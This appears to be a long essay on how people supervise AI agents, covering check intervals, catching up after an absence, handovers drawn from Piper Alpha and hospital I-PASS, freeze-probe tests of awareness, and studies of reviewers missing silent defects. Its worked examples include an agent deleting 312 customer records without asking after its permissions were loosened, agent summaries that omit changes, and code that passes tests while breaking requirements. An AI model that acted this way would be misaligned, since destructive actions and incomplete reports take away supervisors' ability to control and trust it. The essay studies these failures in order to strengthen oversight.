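The agents spend much of their time waiting for human input. PyTorchKR's summary puts this wait at about 80% of the time in interactive sessions, which would fit an agent that works for 15 minutes and then waits for an hour. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that waiting for people accounts for 80% of the delays, which is a weaker claim because delays might be rare. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, like PyTorchKR,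 understood the original report to mean that agents wait longer than they work.

By the fan-out formula, Anthropic's employees have started more agents than they can serve. Hochstein points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much for safety, because an agent waiting for an answer isn't changing anything, so the supervisor's beliefs about its work go out of date more slowly. If a company lets agents proceed without an answer to avoid the waiting, it will get more work done, but its supervisors will know less about that work.

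Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents. The share of work that consists of managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, according to PyTorchKR. All of this evidence comes from one company, which makes the agents it is studying and has unusually skilled users. Employees also chose when to adopt the agents, so comparing adopters with others can't fully separate the agents' effect from existing differences between early adopters and other employees.

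Much larger teams are possible when software can check the result. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written so that a computer can check every step. Dozens of agents had written the first version. Nobody could have an accurate picture of what each of the 1,000 agents was doing, but nobody needed one to know the proof was correct, because the computer would reject any faulty step. The team also needed safety controls, since a proof checker can't prevent an agent from doing something harmful while working on the proof. A team of 1,000 agents with access to customers' accounts would have no equivalent check on most of its work.

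### Choosing an interval

The possible harm is a better basis for choosing how often to look than the outdated share in the first table, which doesn't reflect what the changes do. Let H be the shortest time from an agent's mistake to irreversible harm, and let D be the time the supervisor needs, once they look, to understand the problem and stop or reverse it. The longest safe gap between looks is H − D.

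Suppose an agent might start overwriting 20 customer records a minute, and the company could repair up to 200 by hand, so H is 10 minutes. If the supervisor needs 3 minutes to understand the problem and stop the agent, they have to look at least every 7 minutes. The 8-minute visits from the earlier example would then be too long for the supervisor to attend to another agent, whatever the fan-out formula gives. The agent with the shortest safe gap between checks therefore limits how many others the supervisor can take on.

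| What the agent can do | Time until the harm is permanent | When to look |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a separate copy of some code | No limit while the copy stays separate | When it finishes |
| Delete a storage volume that the host keeps for 48 hours | 48 hours | Once a day |
| Overwrite 20 live records a minute, of which 200 are repairable | 10 minutes | Every 7 minutes |
| Delete data at once, with no other copy | Seconds | No interval is short enough |

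The supervisor's estimate of H can also go out of date, for example when a host changes how long it keeps deleted data. H can also shrink when agents pass work to other agents, because delegation shortens the time between a failure and its consequences, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* explains. A supervisor who is unsure of H should use the shortest plausible value. Alerts can prompt an earlier look, but they shouldn't replace the scheduled one unless the supervisor has tested that they arrive.

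When H is shorter than D, as it was at PocketOS, looking more often can't help. Somebody has to block such an action or make it reversible before the agent starts.

An approval prompt blocks an action until someone approves it, but most of Anthropic's testers gave approval when they shouldn't have. The classifier did much better but still let through about one dangerous command in nine, which is too many if a single one can destroy the only copy of something. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its results suggest that this review shouldn't be one more prompt among fifty. Taking away the agent's permission to delete is safer, and the supervisor can carry out the few necessary deletions.

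Where the agent does need the permission, slowing it down can achieve more than watching it. If software limited the agent in the example to 2 records a minute, H would rise from 10 minutes to 100, and the supervisor could look every 97 minutes instead of every 7. Sent email can't be recalled, but an agent can put its messages in a folder for the mail system to send at five o'clock. A supervisor who checks the folder at four o'clock then has an hour to read them.

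## Catching up after an absence or a handover

A supervisor who checks on an agent at the right moment still has to work out what has changed since the last check, which is a different task from watching. Someone who has been away returns with an old picture of the work, and it feels current because nothing on the screen shows that it is out of date. For example, a file that the agent rewrote in their absence looks the same as one it never touched.

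Movement normally draws the eye to a change. If a glance away or a blank screen hides the movement, people often miss even large changes, an effect psychologists call change blindness. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) explains why change blindness is hard to overcome by effort. To spot a change, the returning person has to compare the present scene with a memory of the earlier one, but people remember few details beyond those they needed at the time.

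### How often people miss changes

People can miss changes even on a simple display. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004), participants had to pick out which of eight objects of interest on a naval display had changed. On nearly a third of trials, they needed at least two attempts. On 15% of trials they made three wrong choices, after which they did no better than chance.

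In a 2003 experiment, Smallman and St. John had students watch for threatening changes among 13 or 40 aircraft, with one-minute breaks for mental arithmetic. Students with an ordinary map display correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes, according to the researchers' summary in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005). These students had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings dropped by 26% after they tried the task.

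*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) reports a follow-up experiment that compared ways of catching up. In it, 35 members of the public monitored about 50 aircraft. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Participants then had to report which aircraft had done something significant, such as turning towards their ship, and what it had done.

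| Aid | Changes reported | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the current map | 60% | 23 seconds to report a change made during an interruption |
| Replay of the missed period at 20 times normal speed | 60% | 32 seconds to report such a change |
| The same replay, with red markers on changed aircraft | Nearly 80% | More changes missed than with markers on the live map |
| Red markers on the live map | Few missed | More wrong descriptions of the change than with any other aid |
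| List of changes, linked to the map | 100% | 10 seconds to report such a change, and the fewest wrong descriptions |

People with no aid missed up to 48% of the changes made during interruptions, but they also missed 30% of those made while they were watching. A replay therefore took time to watch and only gave them another chance to notice changes, which they were already bad at. Participants with the plain replay still liked it. They used it more than 30 times per session, about six times per interruption, and did not use it less as the experiment went on. A supervisor's sense that a tool helps them catch up is therefore poor evidence that it does.

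The red markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people guessed. A "modified" label beside a file name has the same limitation.

The list got a perfect score, but the software knew exactly which changes counted as significant, so the list contained every answer and no distractions. Only seven people used each aid, and the researchers had invented the list themselves. A list of an agent's changes would be less complete, because somebody has to decide beforehand what to record. For this, St. John and Smallman suggest simple "trip wires", which are rules that pick out a change for a person to consider. For an agent, these might cover all deletions, sent messages and changes to permissions.

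Scrolling back through an agent's transcript or watching a recording of its browser is a kind of replay. A transcript may work better than the naval replay because a reader can stop and search it, but the reader still has to recognise what matters. The transcript is probably more useful after a list has shown what changed and the reader wants to know why.

The list in this experiment was in time order, which suited people who had to report everything. In the 2003 experiment, users had to find the most threatening changes, and they could sort the list by aircraft or by type of change. Selecting an entry also highlighted every other change to the same aircraft. In 1988, the crew of a North Sea oil platform had no such link between records.

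### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the most likely cause was a leak from a pump that the night shift had tried to bring back into service. Most of the physical evidence sank, so the inquiry relied heavily on testimony from survivors and other witnesses.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. The day shift had shut down pump A for maintenance, so workers also removed its pressure safety valve for testing. The removal had a separate work permit, the document that authorises a job and records its status. The valve passed its test, but the workers didn't have time to refit it that day. A metal plate, probably not fully tightened, covered the opening.

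The valve workers' supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the state of the job. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American process safety organisation's summary of the inquiry's report, reports that the outgoing and incoming crews discussed the work on the pump at the change of shift, but nobody mentioned the valve. Nobody had recorded it in the control room log or the maintenance log either.

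At about 21:45, pump B stopped and the operators could not restart it. They knew that pump A was out of service but that its maintenance had not begun. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, think it was reasonable to consider using pump A given that knowledge. Two supervisors signed off pump A's permit to prepare for restarting it, according to *Background*, a summary of the witness evidence by Sylvester-Evans (1990). The first explosion came at about 22:00.

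Pump A had been missing a valve since the early afternoon, but the operators believed it was complete. They could not see the gap from where they were, because it was one floor up and about 15 metres away. An accurate written record existed, but the two permits did not refer to each other. Staff filed suspended permits in the safety office by trade, not by location, so someone who went there to ask about pump A would have had to know already to look for a valve job.

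Occidental, the platform's operator, had a procedure that should have caught this. Maintenance and operations staff were supposed to meet, inspect the site and sign permits together. But operators were busy with their own handover at the end of a shift, so maintenance staff had got used to signing the permits and leaving them on a desk. A worker's death in 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the handovers. CCPS reports that managers assumed the permit system was working because they heard of no problems with it.

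The handover explains the first explosion better than the death toll, which also had other causes. For example, the fire pumps were on manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach them to switch them on.

The handover that the night shift received was apparently correct about the pump. In the same way, an accurate account of one job can mislead a supervisor who is taking over an agent. Before using a database, the supervisor needs to know everything that has happened to it, including work by other agents and people.

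### Structured handovers in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) measured what happened when handovers became more structured on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The programme, I-PASS, is named after the five parts of a handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

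The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no control group, so something else that changed at the hospitals may have contributed to the fall in errors, and Starmer and colleagues accept that their design can't prove cause. Harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which counts in the programme's favour because it would probably have fallen too if nurses had just become less thorough at recording problems. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handovers improved at all of them.

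As well as using the five I-PASS headings, doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised in simulations and had senior colleagues observe their handovers. The study can't show which of these mattered, so a team that copies the headings onto a form and skips the practice can't count on the same improvement.

### A procedure for resuming supervision

The naval experiments, Piper Alpha and I-PASS did not involve AI agents, but they suggest an order in which a returning supervisor can work.

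| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State what you believed when you last looked | Carried over from research on interruptions, which has studied notes mainly as reminders of what to do next |
| 2. Read the changes since then, most serious first | Carried over from the naval experiments. With AI agents, Zhao and colleagues found that a clearer display helped people look up facts about finished runs, which is only part of this step |
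| 3. Check the current state directly | Carried over from accident investigations. Studies of agents' reports show why it is needed but did not test it as part of catching up |
| 4. Confirm which permissions and instructions are in force | Carried over from cockpit read-backs. An experiment with an agent has shown that compaction can remove an instruction |
| 5. Act | Carried over from Piper Alpha, where the crew acted before finding the other permit |

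The supervisor of the agent moving 48,000 customer records to a new database, for example, leaves at 18:00 and returns at 08:30 to find a message: "Copy complete. All tests pass. Shall I switch customers to the new database?" The natural response is to answer the question. If an agent is still working when its supervisor returns, it is better to pause the agent before catching up, provided it can stop safely. Naval operators can't pause the aircraft, so supervising agents is easier in this respect.

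**Stating the old belief** is best done before leaving. At 18:00 the supervisor wrote: "Old database has 48,000 records and is unchanged. Agent has copied 31,000. It asks before changing live data." A supervisor who left no note should write down what they remember before reading anything new. They can then compare the written belief with the facts line by line and look up any line they couldn't fill in.

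The supervisor should read a list of the changes made since they last looked, including those made by other people. The agent's log alone isn't enough to compile this list, and the agent's summary can leave things out. In this case, the supervisor combines the log with the database's records and the history of the team's settings file.

| Time | Change, most serious first | Evening belief affected |
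|---|---|---|
| 02:20 | The agent deleted 312 records from both databases as duplicates | The old database is unchanged |
| 01:10 | A colleague loosened the permission setting that all the team's agents share | The agent asks before changing live data |
| 23:30 | The software compacted the agent's working record | The agent still has its instructions |
| 03:00 | The agent finished copying and the tests passed | None, because this was the plan |

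In time order, the deletion would have been third on this list, and it might have been three-hundredth on a real night. Sorting by seriousness lets the supervisor see it while they are still paying attention. They can then switch to time order to understand how it happened, since the loosened setting came an hour before the deletion and probably allowed it. Whoever wrote the ranking rules may not have foreseen every serious event, so the lower entries are also worth skimming.

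**Checking the current state.** The supervisor counts 47,688 records in each database. The tests presumably passed because these totals match. The supervisor can tell that records are missing from both only because the evening note gives a total of 48,000. The company was closed overnight, so no customer could have changed the total. The supervisor looks at some of the 312 deleted records in the evening's backup and finds a father and son who had the same name and address but were separate customers.

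The supervisor checks the agent's current permissions in the software and finds that it can now change live data without asking. They restore the stricter setting for this agent and ask their colleague why it changed. Because the agent's context was compacted, they also ask it to repeat its instructions and give it any that are missing.

The supervisor restores the 312 records, has the agent deal with the real duplicates under supervision, and reruns the tests before answering the question about switching customers. Saying yes at 08:30 would have moved customers to a database that was missing some of their records and was controlled by an agent that no longer had to ask permission.

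All this takes much longer than typing "yes", and it adds to the catching-up time that limits how many agents one person can supervise. Someone who has been away for only five minutes can reasonably skip most of it if the agent can't do lasting harm.

The display can also change when the supervisor returns. St. John and Smallman recommend keeping a list of changes at the edge of the screen during normal monitoring, so it doesn't distract. But in a mission supervision task, they found that people did better when new messages appeared on the main map. They suggest that the extra clutter may be worth it after an interruption, when catching up is the main job.

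### When the next supervisor is another person

An incoming supervisor has no evening note of their own, so the outgoing supervisor has to provide an initial mental model. The I-PASS headings adapt fairly easily to this handover.

| Part of I-PASS | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | The worst thing the agent could do next, and how soon |
| Patient summary | What the agent is doing and how far it has got, with the time somebody last checked |
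| Action list | Unanswered questions, suspended jobs and who will deal with each |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, how to stop the agent and how to undo its work |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The incoming supervisor repeats the main points, including the permissions in force |

The time of the last check matters because the outgoing supervisor's picture may itself be outdated. If they last looked two hours ago, even a fluent handover passes on two-hour-old information, which the incoming supervisor will probably take as current. The incoming supervisor should therefore still check the current state and read all changes since that last check, not just those since the handover conversation.

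Repeating the points back can catch a misunderstanding but not an omission. If Piper Alpha's night shift had repeated everything they heard about pump A, they still would not have heard about the valve. It is better to ask the outgoing supervisor, "What else is anyone doing to this database?" If the outgoing supervisor doesn't know, the incoming one can search the records for the database's name, but this works only if the records are arranged so that one search finds every job.

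Unlike a patient handed over between doctors, an agent may keep sending questions to the previous supervisor's phone and may still hold standing permissions that the previous supervisor granted. The two supervisors should agree when responsibility passes, redirect the questions, and cancel any permission the new supervisor would not have granted.

### When the agent resumes from its own notes

An agent that starts a new session may have only a file of notes from the last one. A note such as "old database unchanged" can go out of date, so the agent is in much the same position as a supervisor returning from an absence. However, the agent's problem is missing information, not a failure of visual attention.

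The same order of steps can help an agent that is resuming work. Its notes should record when and how it made each observation, such as "48,000 records, counted at 18:00". On resuming, the agent should assume these observations may be out of date, look for changes since then and repeat the important measurements before it changes anything. It should also reload its instructions from a file that the supervisor controls. Software can enforce part of this by blocking changes to live data until the agent has recounted the records. These precautions come from the advice for people, and a test on a practice database would show whether a particular agent follows them.

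A supervisor who also catches up by reading the agent's notes will share any mistakes in them. The supervisor can check the agent's version against their own evening note and a fresh count from the database.

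## Testing whether a supervisor's beliefs are current

People are bad at judging whether their own knowledge is up to date, and a supervisor who has read the list of changes and recounted the records will probably feel that theirs is. Asking supervisors factual questions and comparing their answers with the truth is more reliable. Endsley developed a test of this kind for fighter pilots in the late 1980s.

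### Stopping the work and asking

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participants can't predict and blanks their displays. Participants then answer questions about the situation at that instant, and the experimenter marks their answers against the simulator's data.

Endsley sets out rules for testing situation awareness in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). The test questions cover what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) illustrates the first two with a simulated fuel system. A participant can say whether a pump is on by knowing only that pump's state, but to say whether a tank's level is rising, they need to know the state of every pump connected to it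 and how the pumps work together.

The experimenter picks questions at random from a large bank. If the questions covered only the most important things, participants would learn to watch those, and their scores would rise without their general awareness improving. An answer counts as correct if it is close enough to the true value, such as within 10 miles per hour for a speed. Participants should guess when unsure, and a blank counts as wrong.

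The interruptions might change how people work. To test this, Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In some they knew there would be no stop, and in the others they knew there might be one. Neither the stops nor the expectation of a stop significantly changed how many aircraft the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down. Six pilots are too few to rule out a small effect.

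Self-ratings are a poor guide to awareness, but they are easy to collect and researchers still use them. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses them to measure the awareness of people supervising ground and aerial vehicles. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, gives two likely reasons why self-ratings perform poorly. They seem to reflect confidence and workload instead of awareness, and people may rate themselves more highly after a task has gone well. Salmon et al., in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, compared three methods on a planning task and found that only freeze-probe scores correlated significantly with performance.

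A third option is to ask questions while the work continues and the displays stay visible, and to time the answers. The best-known version is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). It suits live work better, but Moens and colleagues report that it detected an expected difference in awareness in only 64% of studies, compared with 85.5% for SAGAT. Some of the expected differences may not have existed, so even a perfect method might not reach 100%. SPAM also harmed performance or added to workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, while none of 11 studies found either effect for SAGAT.

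*Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists six problems with freeze probes, the method SAGAT uses, and considers eye tracking as an alternative. One difficulty is that a freeze probe tests memory. Someone who can read a record count off the screen in two seconds doesn't need to remember it, but they lose marks on a freeze probe if they can't recall it.

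Hiding the screen is useful for detecting outdated beliefs, though, because people act on these beliefs without checking the screen. If it were visible, a supervisor could look up the answer and correct the belief before anyone recorded it.

### A sample test for an agent session

Because most agents can pause, a colleague can often test a supervisor during real work. Suppose an agent is copying 48,000 customer records to a new database. Its supervisor started it at 13:00, last checked it at 13:40 and has been answering email since. At 14:10 a colleague pauses the agent, covers the supervisor's screen and asks ten questions. The colleague gets the correct answers from the databases, software settings and logs, not from the agent.

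| Question | Supervisor's answer | Truth at 14:10 | Was the answer true earlier? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the agent working, waiting or stopped before this test? | Working | Waiting for approval since 14:02 | Yes | Outdated |
| How many records has it copied, to within 2,000? | 30,000 | 38,000 | Yes | Outdated |
| Does its permission mode require approval for deletions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
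| Is your instruction about billing records still in its working record? | Yes | No, compaction dropped it at 13:55 | Yes | Outdated |
| Does the copying script include closed accounts? | Yes | No | Never | Wrong from the start |
| How many of its commands have failed? | "I don't know" | Three | No answer to compare | Never known |
| Is anybody else changing the old database? | No | Yes, a colleague since 14:00 | Yes | Outdated |
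| Which database are customers using? | The old one | The old one | Yes | Correct |
| What will the agent do next if you approve? | Copy more records | Delete 40 duplicates | Yes | Outdated |
| How often does the company back up the old database? | Every night | Every Sunday | Never | Wrong from the start |

Under SAGAT, the supervisor would score two out of ten. It is more useful to report two correct answers, five outdated ones and three things the supervisor never knew. The supervisor was aware of only one of those three gaps. This is a reason to accept "I don't know" as an answer, contrary to SAGAT's rule, so that gaps the supervisor knows about are recorded separately from false beliefs.

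In the fourth column, a guess can look like an outdated belief, because the log can show that an answer was once true but not that the supervisor ever had a reason to believe it. The colleague can reduce this problem by asking, after the last question, where each answer came from.

Checking more often might have corrected most of the supervisor's outdated answers, but not the belief about closed accounts. The supervisor needed to read the script or ask about it before the agent started to get that one right.

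The colleague should then uncover the screen and check which of the answers it shows. Charles Billings, in the volume Garland and Endsley edited, discusses Richard Pew's distinction between the awareness a person has and the best awareness they could get from the information available. If the screen shows "waiting for approval", the supervisor could have known that and may need an alert or a different routine. If nothing on the screen reveals the dropped instruction, training won't help, and somebody has to change the display.

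A team can't conclude much from ten answers collected in one afternoon. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers to each question were enough to compare two designs. A team of five could get 40 answers to each question in four weeks by stopping each person twice a week to ask them all. But if the questions never changed, people would start checking those ten facts, so the team would need a larger bank of questions and more stops to get enough answers to each.

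Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, also writing in the 1995 volume, described a variant for nuclear control rooms that suits questions about change particularly well. They asked operators whether readings had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and counted false alarms as well as misses. A supervisor who always reported a change would miss nothing, but the false alarms would show that they were guessing.

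*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Then, with most of their code hidden, the students answered questions about it, such as which functions it contained and how the page would change if a certain line were different.

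People who used the agent finished faster and produced more accurate pages, but they scored much lower on the questions, even though they could review every edit and read the agent's summaries. They answered right after finishing, so they probably got most of these questions wrong because they had never learned the answers, not because their knowledge was outdated. The study used an older model, GPT-4.1, and its participants were students who faced no consequences if the page broke.

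### When the work looks fine

Knowing what an agent did isn't the same as knowing whether it did it correctly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested the second kind of knowledge. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled what it produced:

- In two tasks the code was correct.
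- In two it was visibly wrong. It failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem.
- In two it was silently wrong. It broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks.

Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing in the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

People resolved the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). They were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures with valid ratings (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

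Few of the failures came from not checking at all.

| How far the participant got | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Had a silent defect and a usable result | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.) The largest loss came between the second and third rows. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total should have been zero. Testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not have revealed it. In five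 tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. Skill in Python was associated with success. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

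The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that the effect soon wears off.

That is plausible, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well. People who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved about 39% of silent defects. If alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Chance or differences between the six people and the rest may account for much of the gap.

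The most encouraging result was that participants resolved more silent defects after they saw how their first three solutions had done. They resolved 18 of 35 in the second round of three tasks, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised more of the defects. Their confidence was as poor a guide as in the first round. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

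The tasks were short, and some defects were much easier to find than others. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. The study also mostly tested how well participants judged a finished result. They didn't have to remember what the agent had done or notice that something had changed while they were away, so a supervisor could do well on it and still have outdated beliefs.

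### Habits that take the place of checking

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who described four habits that help them get through reviews. Each habit can lead to a particular false belief, which a freeze probe can test for.

| Habit | False belief it can produce | Question that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did | The agent carried out every step and did nothing else | Which steps did it skip or add? |
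| Treating passing tests as proof | The code meets every requirement | Which requirement does no test cover? |
| Skimming the output, summary or reasoning | Nothing important is missing or out of place | Which files did it change? |
| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | The work is right, because nothing looks wrong | What would a mistake here look like? |

One developer who relied on plans said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between". A belief based on the plan is out of date as soon as the agent departs from the plan.

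The fourth habit is hard for supervisors to correct on their own. Another developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". A third gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their agreement is some evidence, but the agents may not be independent.

A supervisor's knowledge of code they have reviewed can also become outdated. Some of the developers felt they had to reread everything after asking an agent for a correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Someone who rereads only the corrected lines may still believe something about the rest that was true only of the previous version.

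Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show how people review, but not how often each habit lets a mistake through.

### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues' main argument is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors need knowledge of the work, attention and independent judgement to catch an agent's mistakes, and they keep these abilities by using them. A more capable agent gives them fewer chances to do so, which leaves them poorly prepared for a rare and serious failure. Beginners who delegate from the start may never acquire these abilities.

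They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions accordingly. Tired supervisors tend to approve work that reads smoothly, so training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Supervisors would then find the next version even harder to question.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. First, an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise, whereas a search engine returns a document for the user to judge. Second, people already report losing concentration and skill, and a study of essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people using a language model. Third, agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

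The evidence is strongest for a narrower claim, that people learn less about work they delegate. Balepur and colleagues found this with the students' own code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a randomised trial by Anthropic with 52 mostly junior engineers. Those with AI assistance were not significantly faster, and they scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz straight afterwards. But both experiments show people failing to gain knowledge, not losing an ability they already had.

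Evidence of actual skill loss is limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses the best-known case, a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, the study included only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

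People's skills seem to depend on how they use AI as well as how much. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. But skill was more closely associated with how much they had kept reasoning independently than with how often they had asked for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to teams in elite contests. People in both studies chose how to use AI, so neither study can fully separate the effect of AI use from existing differences between people.

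All of these studies concern people who use AI to do a task. None followed supervisors of agents for months to test the slogan's claim that they become worse at catching mistakes. The feedback loop is a reasonable hypothesis, but no measurements support it, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential".

Their replies to the objection also vary in strength. The difference between a search result and an agent's action is real but means only that adapting is harder. Self-reports and brain recordings of essay writers are weak evidence about supervision. The reply about speed is hard to test, and the results from *Looks Fine to Me* are some evidence against it, because participants improved considerably within a single session. But they had just seen which of their solutions had failed. A supervisor who misses a defect at work may hear about it months later or never, so it is doubtful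 that experience alone will make people adapt.

### Planted errors, practice, rotation and training

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to preserve a supervisor's abilities. Four of them are fairly easy to compare.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting known errors in an agent's work | Writing, tracking and removing the errors | Good for measuring detection, suggestive for improving it | An error reaches live work, or managers use the scores against staff |
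| Doing some of the work without AI | Slower work | Indirect: skill in the task was associated with catching defects | People practise skills they don't need for supervision |
| Rotating people between tasks | A handover each time | No direct test among the studies here | Handovers pass on outdated beliefs |
| Training people to evaluate agents' work | Staff time | Better results after feedback, but no comparison group | People become more confident without becoming more accurate |

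Planted errors provide evidence that ordinary records lack. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* observes that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. It recommends recording when and why operators reject recommendations. But a supervisor may reject nothing because the agent made no errors. If testers plant ten errors and the supervisor approves them all, the agent's reliability can't explain those approvals.

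A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If someone catches five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 19% to 81%. A team can get a useful figure much sooner by pooling its results. The errors also need to vary, or people will learn to find the planted kind and overlook the rest. Teams should plant them in a practice copy where possible, or at least where software will block any that the supervisor misses.

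Planted errors test whether supervisors notice bad work, so they are a poor test of whether supervisors' beliefs are current. A supervisor might catch a wrong total without knowing that the agent's permissions changed an hour ago. A team that wants to test both needs freeze probes as well.

The case for practising without AI is stronger than its indirect evidence might suggest. In *Looks Fine to Me*, success was associated with Python skill but not with experience with agents, so more hours of supervising may not make someone a better supervisor. A developer could write one small feature a week without AI, in the part of the code where a missed mistake would do the most harm. It is unknown whether that is enough to maintain the skill.

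Rotation makes the most sense as a way to limit fatigue during long sessions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Switching between versions also gives people practice and may avoid a handover. When a supervisor is moved off a half-finished job, someone else has to learn its state from scratch, which seems worthwhile only if the first person is clearly too tired to continue.

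Training should probably focus on choosing tests that could expose a mistake, since most reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to do this. A trainer could give people the charges task and ask which example would reveal a missing refund. There is some evidence that teaching people to monitor their own attention would also help, but this is less certain. Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect, but they rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught it. It is therefore more useful for supervisors to ask themselves whether they checked less carefully than usual than whether they are sure.

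These tests produce data about employees. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start to aim to score well on the measure. For example, if a manager rewards long reviews, staff can leave the review window open while they do something else.

Counting activity could be an even worse test. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who resolved a silent defect did not type for 62% of the time, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that flags idle employees would have flagged the better reviewers, who may have been reading or thinking.

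An employer can limit the harm by telling staff that it plants errors, without saying when. It can give each person their own results promptly, since feedback is the part of testing most likely to help them improve, and show managers only the team's total. If the total falls, managers can first check how much work each person has to review, because the job may have become impossible to do well.
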